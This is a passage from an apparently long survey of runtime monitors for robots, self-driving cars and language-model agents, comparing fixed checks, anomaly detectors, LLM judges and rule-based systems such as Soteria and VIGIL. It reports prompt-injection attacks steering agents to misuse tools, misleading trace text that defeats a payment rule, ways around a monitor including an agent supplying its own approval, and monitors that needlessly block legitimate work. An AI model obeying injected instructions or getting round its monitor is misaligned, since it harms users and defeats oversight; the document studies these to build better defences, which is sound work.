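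The monitor also raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the steps when the plan was sound. At the simulation's ten steps per second, that is about two to six flagged steps per minute of driving. These false alarms did no harm in the replay, but on a road, needless hard braking can get a car hit from behind.

The paper presents these results as proof that the reversal can happen and does not claim that the numbers carry over to real vehicles. The drivers it tested were immature and crashed roughly every one to three kilometres even at the end of training. All five came from a single training run, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. It leaves open whether the effect would grow if developers used the monitor's alarms to train the driver.

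### Switching while recovery is still possible

A change in the mix of hazards would not matter if the monitor could avert every hazard. Runtime assurance is meant to guarantee this for a limited set of hazards by switching to a trusted fallback while the fallback can still help. In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues worked out the conditions for this guarantee in robots and tested them on a drone.

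The designers begin with a recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the robot safe indefinitely. Being safe at the moment isn't enough for a state to belong to it. A cart one metre from a wall has not hit anything, but at full speed it can no longer stop. Every Δ seconds, the monitor reads the robot's state and applies two rules:

- If the planner is in control and any sequence of actions could take the robot out of the recoverable region within 2Δ, the fallback takes over.
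- If the fallback is in control and the robot has reached an inner region, from which no actions could take it out of the recoverable region within 2Δ, the planner gets control back.

The monitor has to look two intervals (2Δ) ahead because one may pass before its next check and another before the fallback acts. Suppose a check finds that the robot cannot leave the recoverable region within 2Δ. At the next check, the robot is still inside and needs at least another Δ to leave. If the monitor switches to the fallback then, the fallback acts within that time and keeps the robot inside from then on.

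For example, suppose a cart has a top speed of 5 metres per second, its fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and its monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. At top speed the cart needs 5²/(2 × 5) = 2.5 metres to stop, and it can travel another metre in two check intervals, so the fallback must take control when the cart is 3.5 metres from the wall. If the monitor checked only every half-second, the distance would be 7.5 metres. A slower monitor therefore leaves the planner less space to use.

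Like the earlier result for safety properties, the proof holds however the planner chooses its actions, as long as the designers have allowed for every action it can output. This guarantee is much stronger than a coverage figure from tests, but it covers only the dangers included in the definition of the recoverable region. It also holds only if the monitor knows the robot's true state and the programs run on time.

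The drone patrolled a simulated city. It had three fallbacks. One flew it cautiously between points, and another landed it before the battery could run out. The third backed up the route planner, a standard program in which Desai and colleagues had planted errors that sent some routes into obstacles. In one test over a fixed course, the fast controller alone took 10 seconds but could collide, the cautious one took 24 seconds, and the two combined took 14.

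In 104 hours of simulated flight, the drone covered about 1,500 kilometres. A fallback took over and averted a potential failure 109 times, and the untrusted components were still in control more than 96% of the time. The drone also crashed 34 times, each time because the computer did not run the fallback soon enough after the monitor had detected the danger and switched to it. If these crashes are in addition to the 109 averted failures, as the paper's wording suggests, the fallbacks dealt with about 76% of the dangers the monitor detected.

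The crashes don't contradict the proof, because the proof requires the fallback to run within Δ and the computer did not ensure this. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, would prevent such crashes, but they left that for later work. The result illustrates how a monitor can detect every danger that matters and still have poor coverage.

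### Allowing for an uncertain world

Non-determinism also comes from outside the planner. A cart's brakes may grip less well on a wet floor, and wind may push a drone off course. This uncertainty affects the fallback too, so designers have to shrink the recoverable region until the fallback can handle every disturbance they consider possible.

Suppose the cart's brakes can slow it by somewhere between 4 and 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor knows the cart's position only to within 0.3 metres. The monitor must assume the weakest braking, which increases the stopping distance from 2.5 to about 3.1 metres. The monitor's delay adds 1 metre and the position error adds 0.3 metres, so the fallback has to take control more than 4.4 metres from the wall instead of 3.5. In a small room, the cart might never reach full speed.

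Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, state the general condition. The system's next state is f(x, u, d), where x is the current state, u is the planner's action and d is a disturbance that can take any value in a set D. No probabilities are involved. The planner may take the system outside the backup's region B if it can supply a series of control rules g₀, g₁, … that will bring the system back. The monitor calculates which states are possible after each step:

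X₀ = {x}, Xᵢ₊₁ = {f(y, gᵢ(y), d) : y ∈ Xᵢ, d ∈ D}.

The monitor approves the proposal only if, within a fixed number of steps, one of these sets of possible states lies entirely inside B. Otherwise, it rejects the proposal and uses the last series of rules it approved. Without disturbances, each set contains a single state, so the test is much easier to pass. Calculating the sets exactly can take too long, so the monitor may use larger sets that are sure to contain them. This preserves safety but leads to more rejections.

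A "state" here includes the state of an automaton like the one for rule 1, so the method can also enforce rules about the order of events. The monitor needs to check only the proposal's final state, because a violation is permanent and B contains no violated states.

Abate and colleagues demonstrated this with a one-tenth-scale racing car, using a person with a game controller as the planner. Their rule, from the film *Back to the Future*, required the car to pass a clock tower at more than 2 metres per second. The backup could keep the rule by stopping before the tower. The system delayed the driver's commands by 250 milliseconds so that the monitor could check them in advance. The driver accelerated safely until stopping before the tower was no longer certain to work, then gave commands that might have taken the car past it too slowly. The monitor replaced them with the stored commands,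 and the car passed fast enough. A monitor that braked at any sign of trouble could have broken the rule, because the safe response was to keep going.

The worst-case approach is harder to apply in traffic. A monitor that allows for every movement a pedestrian could make may leave a fast-moving car with almost no states from which it can recover. If the monitor assumes that pedestrians behave reasonably, the car can move, but the guarantee then holds only when they do.

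### Checking what a plan assumes

A monitor can check whether the conditions the plan depends on still hold, instead of judging the planner's actions. The robot executor of 1971 did this using facts that its planner supplied. *RVPLAN* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2022) generates such monitors automatically, and one of its two methods does not need the plan.

Their example is a rover that inspects tanks of radioactive material on a grid. A standard description of the rover's actions lists what must be true before each one. To move right, for instance, the rover must be in the starting cell, and the next cell must be empty and free of high radiation. The software turns these conditions into a formula that applies to every such move. The formula requires the latest observations to show that each condition holds, such as the next cell being empty. If an obstacle has appeared since the planner made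 its plan, the monitor reports a violation.

This version uses only the descriptions of the actions, so it would work equally well with an opaque planner that chose from the same actions. However, it needs those descriptions to be correct and the observations to be fresh. If nobody observes the new obstacle, the latest observation still shows the cell as empty. Ferrando and Cardoso measured only computing time, not detection or false-alarm rates. Generating the formulas took less than a tenth of a second.

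A plan can depend on assumptions that aren't in any list of conditions. In *Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions*, Zudaire, Gorostiaga and colleagues consider a drone that searches for a missing person by photographing an area cell by cell. The planner treats a cell as searched once the drone has visited it and taken a picture. If the drone was tilting when it took the picture, the picture may have missed part of the cell. If the person was in that part, the drone still completes its plan and the rescuers wrongly conclude that the person isn't there, which the researchers call a silent mission failure.

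One monitor checks that a search-and-rescue drone stays within a metre of its target, high enough, and level to within about 3 degrees for as long as its camera might be taking a picture. In a test, a small drone flew over an area divided into 116 cells of 4 by 4 metres, and after the flight the monitor's log showed violations. From a violation, rescuers would know to search that cell again, but not whether the person they were looking for was there. The monitor used less than 13.4 megabytes of memory on a tiny onboard computer.

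Small differences in how people write such a check matter. Zudaire and colleagues print a simplified version that requires the roll angle to be below the limit but does not take its absolute value, so it would accept a steep tilt to the other side. Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues take the absolute value in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, but their version requires only an altitude above zero, where the other requires 8 metres, so it would accept a picture taken from just above the ground.

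Other monitors by the same group predict violations. In a simulated patrol, the wind grew steadily stronger while the monitor repeatedly simulated the rest of the aircraft's path. When it predicted that the aircraft would miss its target by more than 100 metres, the system calculated a new route. Later the wind became too strong to correct for, and the system sent the aircraft home. These flights show that the method works in a few cases, but the researchers did not measure how often it misses a violation or raises a false alarm.

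### Requiring evidence from the planner

All the monitors described so far need accurate information about the world. For a self-driving car, getting it is probably the hardest part of the task. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that a monitor for such a car should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent accidents in a wide range of typical conditions. It also argues that a conventional monitor cannot meet all three requirements.

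Lidar picks up reflections from snowflakes, so a monitor that brakes whenever a few readings are close will brake for snow. If it instead waits until 10% of the readings are close, it may miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. Software that can distinguish snow from a motorcycle might solve this, but it could be too complex to verify. Verifying even conventional software takes a lot of work. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, was about 200,000 lines long and took 25 to 30 person-years.

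Certified Control leaves the difficult work to the planner and gives the monitor only the checking. With each proposed action, the planner must submit a certificate containing

- the action, such as driving on at the current speed,
- a selection of sensor readings, each with a digital signature from the sensor, and
- if necessary, an interpretation, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

To show that the road is clear, the planner selects lidar readings that reach far enough ahead and are close enough together to cover the whole width and height of the car's path. Each reading is evidence that nothing blocked the laser along that line. The monitor checks the readings' distances and spacing, as well as the sensor's signatures, which the planner cannot forge. The monitor doesn't need to recognise snow, because the planner can leave out the readings that hit snowflakes. If the planner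 left out the readings that hit a motorcycle, the monitor would find a gap, because there would be no distant readings from behind the motorcycle to fill it.

This works because checking evidence is often much easier than finding it. The signed readings serve the same purpose here as the warehouse scan did for the refund monitor. The sensors, brakes and steering still have to be trustworthy, and a certificate about the path ahead does not protect against a vehicle about to enter it from the side. The planner can now cause needless stops too, since the monitor will block a safe action if the planner fails to assemble the evidence for it.

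Jackson and colleagues implemented the lidar certificate on a race car and formally verified it. They also designed certificates for keeping to a lane but had not yet verified them. Lane markings are a harder case because the evidence is a camera image, which has to be interpreted.

### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

Newer robots often use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. A robot told to put a carrot in a bowl may pick it up correctly and then drop it beside the bowl. Researchers can't easily write a rule for every way a grasp can slip, so they train detectors on past runs instead.

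*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several approaches by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound runs that raise no alarm. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. The table gives some of the existing methods' results on a simulated benchmark, where the robot's model, OpenVLA, succeeded in 51% of its runs.

| What the detector uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
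|---|---|---|
| The model's uncertainty about its output (maximum entropy) | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Statistical distance from successful runs (Mahalanobis) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Similarity to the nearest past runs (cosine) | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The model's own uncertainty gave no useful warning here. The other two methods are anomaly detectors, and both did much worse on new tasks, where even a successful run looks unusual. STAC, a 2024 method, scored 0.67 on familiar tasks. It is slow because it has the model generate each action several times.

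The detector that Park and colleagues propose is a small neural network that reads the robot model's internal representation of each action. Its training data include only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. An earlier method, SAFE, labelled every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the perfectly good movements before the mistake. The new method instead compares the highest score sₜ in a failed run with the highest in a successful run, and penalises the detector by

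max(0, m − max sₜ(failed) + max sₜ(successful)).

The penalty is zero once the failed run's peak exceeds the other run's peak by at least the margin m, so the detector learns to find some moment that distinguishes the failure, wherever it occurs. Another penalty trains the detector to keep scores higher after their sharpest rise than before it.

Across the tests, the new detector's balanced accuracy was up to 11.7% higher than that of the best comparable trained detector. It was also 13.1% more accurate than a monitor based on a vision-language model, and more than 2,000 times faster. Its alarms tended to come close to the moment people had marked as the start of the failure.

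The researchers set the alarm threshold using conformal prediction. They apply the detector to successful runs it was not trained on and choose a threshold for each moment, so that a new successful run has at most a chosen probability α of raising a false alarm. This guarantee holds only if the new run comes from the same mix of conditions as the earlier ones. It does not limit missed failures, since a detector that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it.

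As with the refund monitor, most alarms would be false if failures were rare. A detector that catches 76% of failures and raises false alarms on 24% of successful runs has a balanced accuracy of 0.76, but if the robot failed in only 1 run in 100, about 3% of the detector's alarms would be real.

A trained detector of this kind can be deterministic, but it is not simple, and nobody has proved which failures it will catch. It also depends on the internals of a particular model, so developers would probably have to retrain it after every significant update. However, it can detect failures that nobody described beforehand, as long as people could recognise and label similar ones afterwards.

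### What simulation can and cannot show

In simulation, researchers can replay a run with the monitor on to see whether it changes the outcome. On a real road, if a car brakes hard and no crash follows, investigators often can't tell whether the monitor prevented a crash or raised a false alarm. Simulation also produces plenty of failures to study, whereas fatal crashes on real roads are rare. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers.

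Simulated rates depend on what the designers left out. Desai and colleagues assumed that there was no wind, that all obstacles stood still in known places, and that the drone's estimate of its own state was accurate. In the driving study, false alarms could not cause accidents, and the lidar was simplified because simulating it in full detail took too much computing. These choices probably make the systems look better than they would in use. But the late fallbacks made the drone look worse, if a real drone's computer would run the software with fewer delays.

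The replay in the driving study also ended as soon as braking had averted the crash, so the study could not show whether the driver would have gone straight back into the same danger. Desai and colleagues did test for this, because they returned control to the planner after each recovery.

Simulation is most dependable for refuting general claims. One sound example is enough to show that retraining a planner can make a monitored system less safe, even if the simulated car is unrealistic. To estimate how often this happens in mature vehicles, researchers would need many training runs, realistic traffic and a monitor whose false alarms have consequences. They could also record the type of hazard before each crash to see whether coverage fell because there were fewer easy hazards or more hard ones.

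## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent affects the outside world only through its tool calls, so a program placed between the agent and its tools can record every call and stop it before it runs. This makes agents easier to monitor than robots, which may already be moving when the monitor detects a problem. But engineers can calculate a robot's stopping distance, and they have no comparable formula for deciding which refunds are safe to pay. Researchers have tried monitoring agents with fixed checks against written rules, anomaly detectors, and judges, which are separate language models that read the trace and decide whether the agent has gone wrong.

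### Fixed checks, an anomaly detector and a judge

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested all three. The study, a single-author preprint, covers 2,823 agent runs in 25 datasets. The agents used three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and one commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 770 runs, they used real tools.

Only a small part of this collection supports the direct comparison between fixed checks and the anomaly detector. This part consists of tasks in which an agent gathers figures with its tools and reports a total. One check recomputes the total from the tool results the agent received. Another confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. Neither check has access to the correct answer.

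The anomaly detector turns each step into a list of numbers describing the text, the tool call, the time taken and the model's uncertainty about its words. A small network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the next step's numbers, and a CUSUM test adds up the prediction errors until their total reaches a threshold. Dubey measured the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a different set of 161 prompts, so its figures are only roughly comparable with the others.

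| | Fixed checks | Anomaly detector | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 60%, or 96% with the check for required calls | 54% | 55% |
| False alarms | 0 of 63 sound runs | 11 of 63 (17%) | 5% |
| Delay | The check on totals has to wait for the final answer | Under a millisecond of computing per step, but several steps may pass before the alarm | One model call per judgement |
| Effect on task success | Retries raised it from 52% to 73% | Retries repaired one type of failure | Not reported |

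The check for required calls made the biggest difference. It catches omissions, which leave nothing unusual in the trace, but somebody has to list the required calls beforehand. The rise from 60% to 96% therefore roughly measures how much listing the agent's duties added in this test. The false-alarm figure is uncertain because, with only 63 clean runs, the true rate could be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence.

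Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting the failures in this same set, which gave the checks an advantage on it. A fairer test applied the unchanged checks to 120 later runs on new tasks. They caught 54% of failures, or 93% when the check for required calls was included, and raised no alarms in 64 sound runs. They caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of the eight runs in which the agent made something up. When a Llama model attempted the same tasks, the checks caught all 110 failures, but only 10 runs succeeded, too few to show much about false alarms.

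Dubey also raised the temperature from 0.2 to 0.9, which makes the agent's choices more random. The fixed checks did about as well as before, catching 65% of failures, or 96% with the check for required calls. The anomaly detector's detection rate fell from 54% to 40%. This fits the theory, since an anomaly detector depends on how the agent usually behaves, unlike a check on whether a total is right.

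### Detection by type of failure

The rates differ widely between types of failure, which the overall rates don't show. In most of the cases below, Dubey caused the fault deliberately, for example by corrupting a tool's result partway through the run. A range shows the lowest and highest rates across datasets.

| Failure | Anomaly detector | Judge | Fixed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats the same actions | 48–100% | Not reported | 44% |
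| Tool errors pile up | 17–100% | Not reported | 0% |
| The agent drifts from its goal | 66–86% on four of five datasets | 21 of 21 | 0% |
| Corrupted content reaches the agent | 100% on one dataset | 18% | 46% |
| The agent stops without finishing | Missed | Not reported | 7 of 7 |
| The agent invents a figure | 1 of 3 | Not reported | 26 of 26, in runs designed to provoke invention |

The fixed check in the first four rows tests whether a tool's result has a form the tool can return. It raised no alarm in 1,825 healthy runs, and 215 of its 218 detections came within one step of the fault. A five-line program that tests whether the last step contains an answer caught the unfinished runs, and the check on totals caught the invented figures.

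*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) applies similar checks to agents that write data-processing programs. Such a program can drop 95% of a table's rows without producing an error message. Khurana's monitor compares row counts and missing values with fixed thresholds, without calling a language model.

The judge did well where the meaning of the agent's work mattered and badly where data had changed. The anomaly detector showed the reverse, so Dubey proposed calling the judge only when the detector's result was uncertain. In a simulation that assumed a judge with 90% detection, this kept 82% of the detections that judging every step would give, using about 8% of the model calls. With the judge's measured rates, it kept only 43%.

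None of these monitors can detect a wrong but plausible number in a tool's result without an outside reference, for the same reason that the refund for the wrong garment was undetectable. Slow drift also evaded the anomaly detectors. An agent that changes its goal gradually may never take the kind of unusual step that an abrupt change produces.

### Recalibrating the anomaly detector

An anomaly detector trained on one agent's healthy runs can fail on another agent. Dubey trained one on a Qwen model's healthy runs and applied it to a Llama model with the same tasks and tools. It flagged 75% of healthy runs, and the probability that a failed run scored higher than a healthy one was 0.527, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. After recalibration on the Llama model's healthy runs, this probability rose to 0.885.

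Recalibration takes 1.7 seconds of computing, but somebody first has to collect runs of the new agent and confirm that they are healthy. The shop would have to do this whenever its supplier changed the model. The fixed checks worked on both models without adjustment.

The detector also needs time after the first mistake. On a benchmark built by other researchers, it caught only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to allow a 5% false-alarm rate. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first mistake. When at least nine steps remained after the mistake, the detector caught 51% of failures.

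Failures that nobody had planted were even harder to detect. In 30 runs at the higher temperature, the agent failed 11 times on its own. The detector caught one of three invented figures, and it raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs even after Dubey had calibrated it at that temperature. Dubey doesn't consider detections at that false-alarm rate good enough for practical use.

### Retrying after an alarm

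A non-deterministic agent may succeed on a second attempt. Dubey took the 55 failed runs that the fixed checks had flagged, returned each to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and ran it again from there. Retrying alone recovered 16% of these runs, while retrying after telling the agent which check had failed recovered 45%. The second method raised success over all 120 tasks from 52% to 73% and required about one extra model call per run.

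Giving the agent the recomputed values as well recovered 36%, so the improvement did not come from supplying the correct answer. The retries did not break any correct runs, because the checks had flagged none of them. A monitor with 17% false alarms would put many correct answers at risk by triggering retries on them.

Retries helped much less after alarms from the anomaly detector. In a separate test with 25 live runs, retries repaired four of the five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but none of the runs that failed in other ways. If a tool is broken, trying again produces the same result. The alarm was still useful for agents stuck in a loop, because it ended the run after 10 steps instead of 30.

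### What the trace has to record

The check on totals works because the trace contains both the figures and the total. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, studied traces that often leave out what a rule refers to. They checked only runs already recorded in public security benchmarks, using MonPoly, a standard runtime-verification tool for rules about time and data. In the harmful runs, an attacker had tried to steer the agent into misusing its tools.

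Each of their five general rules requires prior approval for one class of risky action, such as deleting something, moving money or sending data externally.

| Recorded runs | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark | 1,354 of 1,931 (70%) |
| Attack sequences in the STAC benchmark | 347 of 483 (72%) |
| Ordinary runs in AgentDojo | 36 of 123 (29%) |

The false alarms occurred because AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals. The user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so a rule against unapproved payments flags every payment. A list of risky tool names would have given the same results. On banking tasks, where ordinary customers also move money, the rules flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of ordinary runs. The monitoring tool did not cause the false alarms, since two other tools flagged exactly the same 347 sequences in STAC.

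A more precise rule needs more information. An agent that reads a message, looks up past transactions and then sends money could be paying a regular supplier or a thief. The calls are the same in both cases, but only the supplier appears in the account's history. When Kekatos and colleagues flagged only payments to unknown recipients, false alarms on banking runs fell from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. There were only 25 ordinary banking runs, but across all the models in the benchmark, the new rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 ordinary runs and added none.

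The rule also depends on a reliable history. Outsiders can influence some of the text in a trace, and if the monitor reads that text as an account record, it will treat an attacker as a known recipient. In tests, such misleading text defeated the rule in 94% of the banking runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers then changed the rule to accept a recipient only from the response to a lookup the agent had actually made. The same text then had no effect, and detection and false alarms were unchanged.

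They conclude that what the trace records matters as much as what the specification language can express. They propose recording twelve items for each event, including its time, its source and any approval. This looks feasible based on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to ask before changing anything. In 1,039 of its 1,980 runs, the trace contains explicit permission before the change.

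In AgentDojo, the general rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52% of successful attacks and at that call in 18%. They raised no alarm in the other 30%. An alarm at the final call is early enough only if the monitor can block that call. Since the study used recordings, it measured detection and not coverage.

### How Soteria decides on a tool call

Two systems from 2026 make this decision before a call takes effect. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which begins with formal rules that a language model drafts and people correct. One rule for an airline allows the agent to cancel a reservation only after a call has confirmed that the passenger has not flown any part of it.

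For each request, the agent writes a plan in a small programming language, and an automatic verifier checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules. If the plan fails, the agent can revise it up to eight times. If no plan passes in full, the system continues with the best partly verified one. The agent may also depart from its plan, so a monitor checks each call it proposes:

1. The monitor tests whether the inputs meet the tool's stated requirements.
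2. It adds the proposed call to the trace so far and tests whether the longer trace would break a rule.
3. If either test fails, it blocks the call. The agent then receives the reason and the remaining steps of its plan.
4. Otherwise the call goes ahead, and the monitor tests whether the result matches the tool's description. If it doesn't, the monitor stops the run, because the plan relied on that description.

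Agents under Soteria broke no rules on 207 tasks with four language models, but He and colleagues counted violations with the same rules that the monitor enforces. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The result shows that the monitor worked as designed, but not that the rules covered everything a customer might object to.

Task completion is more informative because it depends on whether the agent achieved the intended outcome. The table shows the share of tasks completed, ignoring violations, for two of the models. The judge is NeMo Guardrails, which queries a language model about each proposed action.

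| Tasks | Model | No monitor | Judge | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 70% | 88% |
| Airline (50) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 52% | 70% |
| Retail (114) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 43% | 90% |
| Retail (114) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 28% | 56% |
| Files and documents (43) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% | 21% | 19% |
| Files and documents (43) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 14% | 9% |

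Soteria helped considerably on the customer-service tasks, although part of the improvement came from the plan. The judge did little to prevent violations on these tasks. On the airline tasks, the four models together committed 93 violations without a monitor and 82 with the judge.

Both models in the table completed fewer file and document tasks under Soteria. Opus completed 8 instead of 13, and Haiku 4 instead of 7. (The other two models did not get worse.) The main results don't include a count of wrongly blocked calls, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop was legitimate work. Most tasks these models completed without a monitor involved a violation. But one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and an agent that skips this step may still have done the job properly.

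Soteria also costs more to run in customer service. The agent writes a new plan each time the customer replies, which raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 without a monitor to $0.80. File and document tasks need only one plan, and Soteria lowered their cost with Opus from $0.97 to $0.43.

### How VIGIL decides

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, deal with "skills", which are packages of instructions and programs that extend what an agent can do. Their documentation often contains rules, for instance that the agent must validate a file before using it. VIGIL checks a proposed call in four steps:

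1. It translates the tool calls so far into events with standard names, arguments and results.
2. It applies the general rule to the details of this run, so that "validate a file before using it" becomes a requirement about the particular file the agent is about to use.
3. A solver tests whether the events, including the proposed call, contradict that requirement.
4. If they do, VIGIL blocks the call and identifies the event responsible. The surrounding system can then stop the run, ask a person or let the agent try another way.

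VIGIL's solver is deterministic, but the system as a whole is not fully so. A language model drafts the formal rules from the documentation, using names that occur in the run, so two runs might be checked against slightly different rules. A team that needed repeatable verdicts could store the drafted rules and reuse them. This would also save time, because VIGIL takes 4.4 seconds per run on average, of which drafting takes about 4 and the solver about 0.3.

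Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs. It detected 69 of 72 violations and raised false alarms on 8 of 80 sound runs, so in live use it would have interrupted about one sound run in ten. Because the runs were recorded, the test could not show whether the agents would have recovered.

The errors had two main causes. In one missed violation, a program deleted a file before checking that its archive copy was intact, but both actions happened inside the program and never appeared in the trace. In one false alarm, the documentation restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a change to a single appointment.

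VIGIL also raised 44 alerts in 216 runs with published skills, and the researchers confirmed that 34 were violations. In one case, Databricks' instructions required the agent to stop if a program was out of date, but the agent continued. In another, NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on retries, so an agent could keep submitting expensive computing jobs. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

### The same model as drafter and as judge

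The VIGIL study offers a useful comparison because it used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to draft its rules and to serve as the judge. As the judge, the model read the whole trace and directly assessed whether the agent had broken the rules.

| Recorded runs | VIGIL: violations detected | VIGIL: false alarms | Judge: violations detected | Judge: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 69 of 72 | 8 of 80 | 48 of 72 | 5 of 80 |
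| AgentDojo | 298 of 300 | 35 of 329 | 297 of 300 | 34 of 329 |
| SafeAgentBench (household robots) | 234 of 248 | 4 of 298 | 222 of 248 | 41 of 298 |

The judge missed a third of the violations in the skills test, where many rules concern the order of events or require two calls to refer to the same file. A program that checks every event handles such rules more reliably. On AgentDojo, where a single call is usually enough to reveal a violation, the judge and the program performed almost equally well.

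However, better detection doesn't make the alarms more trustworthy. At the rates measured in the skills test, if 1 run in 100 broke a rule, about 9% of VIGIL's alarms and about 10% of the judge's would be correct.

Fixed rules are bad at detecting failures that depend on what a text means. Kekatos and colleagues also applied their general rules to R-Judge, a collection of agent records whose unsafe cases often involve misinformation, bad advice or breaches of privacy. The rules flagged only 24% of unsafe records and 16% of safe ones. A shop could therefore use fixed rules to check payments and a judge to check the wording of replies, but it would still have to measure the judge's error rates on its own agent.

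### Duties that fall due later

A monitor that checks each call before it happens can't immediately enforce a rule that requires a later action. Soteria checks in advance that the plan includes the required action, and both systems check at the end of the run for required actions that never happened. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives a formal account of such rules.

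Their contracts have two parts. The assumption states what the agent may expect from its surroundings, and the guarantee states what it must do in return. For the refund agent, the assumption could be that the shop's policy service supplies a valid refund limit, and the guarantee that the agent stays within it. Software converts each contract into a deterministic automaton, which gives one of three verdicts as the run proceeds:

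- "Idle" means that the assumption has failed for good, so the agent no longer has to keep its side.
- "Fail" means that the agent has broken the guarantee in a way that no later event can repair.
- "Active" covers everything else, including duties that the agent has yet to fulfil.

The monitor blocks a call in advance only if the call would permanently break an assumption or a guarantee. If a duty is still unfulfilled when the session ends, the verdict changes from "active" to "fail". The refund agent's rule about replies therefore gets a definite verdict once the chat is over, which is too late for a customer still waiting for a reply.

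The separate assumption helps the shop decide who is responsible. If the policy service supplied no valid limit, the monitor reports a fault in the agent's surroundings rather than in the agent. Xiao and colleagues report that the approach performs competitively with judges and other guardrails on four benchmarks, with a far shorter delay per call.

### An agent that did not know the rules

Recorded runs can't show how an agent reacts when a monitor refuses a call. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, tested this reaction in 400 simulated medical evacuations. The planner had to evacuate a casualty as quickly as possible, which included getting the casualty's record to a medical facility. It knew the travel times but not the rules about who may receive medical records. The monitor tried each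 call on a copy of the simulated world and allowed it only if the result complied with the rules.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with a violation | 77% | 0% |
| Missions that delivered the record | 100% | 85% |

The monitor refused at least one call in 308 missions. In 248 of them, the planner still delivered the record lawfully, usually after two extra tool calls. In the other 60, no permitted facility was within reach, and the planner stopped without delivering the record. Those refusals were correct under the rules, but a commander might object to them, which would make them false alarms in the sense used here.

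This planner was a deterministic program, not a language model, and the researchers had written its responses to refusals. If the destination was wrong, it tried the next facility, and if an authorisation was missing, it asked for one. A language model may respond less sensibly. In a separate test, a small Llama model received planted instructions that encouraged a violation. It committed a violation in 6 of 12 missions without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. In ordinary missions, the monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls per mission, although the model had committed a violation in only 1 of 12 such missions without it. Twelve missions per condition are too few to estimate precise rates, but the results suggest that refusals can considerably hinder legitimate work.

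Random variation in the missions also exposed a fault in the monitor. Two of its checks looked up the same authorisation under different names, so it refused all 33 legitimate missions of one type. Because the monitor is deterministic, it repeated the error consistently, which made the fault easy to find.

Kekatos and colleagues then looked for ways around the monitor. They found that some tools could produce a forbidden result without triggering the relevant check, and that the agent could supply an approval that should have come from someone else. The rules were adequate, but they protected the records only after the researchers made the monitor cover every tool and record who had issued each approval.

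### Small tests and familiar failures

All these studies test their most important claims on small task sets. The direct comparison between fixed checks and an anomaly detector has 63 sound runs, VIGIL's main test has 80, and Soteria's has 207 tasks. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000, a team would need 2,995 sound runs without an alarm. Dubey's check on the form of tool results comes closest, with no alarms in 1,825.

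The failures are also mostly of known types, because researchers planted them or chose them from benchmarks. Natural failures are hard to collect. Dubey planned a separate study of invented information and set a minimum of ten cases in advance, but 55 runs produced only two, so Dubey made no claim about detection from that study.

In most of the experiments, the people who ran the tests also wrote the rules. Dubey wrote the rules after seeing the failures, and He et al. revised theirs during the audit. In the evacuation study, Kekatos et al. acknowledge that a specification will look good when tested on attacks designed against it. Detection rates would probably be lower for a team that wrote its rules before knowing how its agent would fail.

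VIGIL's main test comes closest to separating the two roles, because VIGIL takes its rules from documentation written by the skills' developers. But Li and colleagues selected runs where an enforceable rule seemed relevant and counted only violations of those rules. They would have counted an agent as sound if it pasted a customer's address into a reply and no rule forbade it.

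## Studies of how specifications are written and what they leave out

A shop has to write its rules before it knows what will go wrong, unlike some of the researchers who tested agents. If it waits for a bad outcome before deciding what counts as the agent's fault, it can't test a monitor beforehand, because there is no standard to test it against.

### Why the rules have to come first

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that an "intention" can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless people settle beforehand which of these counts, they can later describe almost any harmful outcome as unintended.

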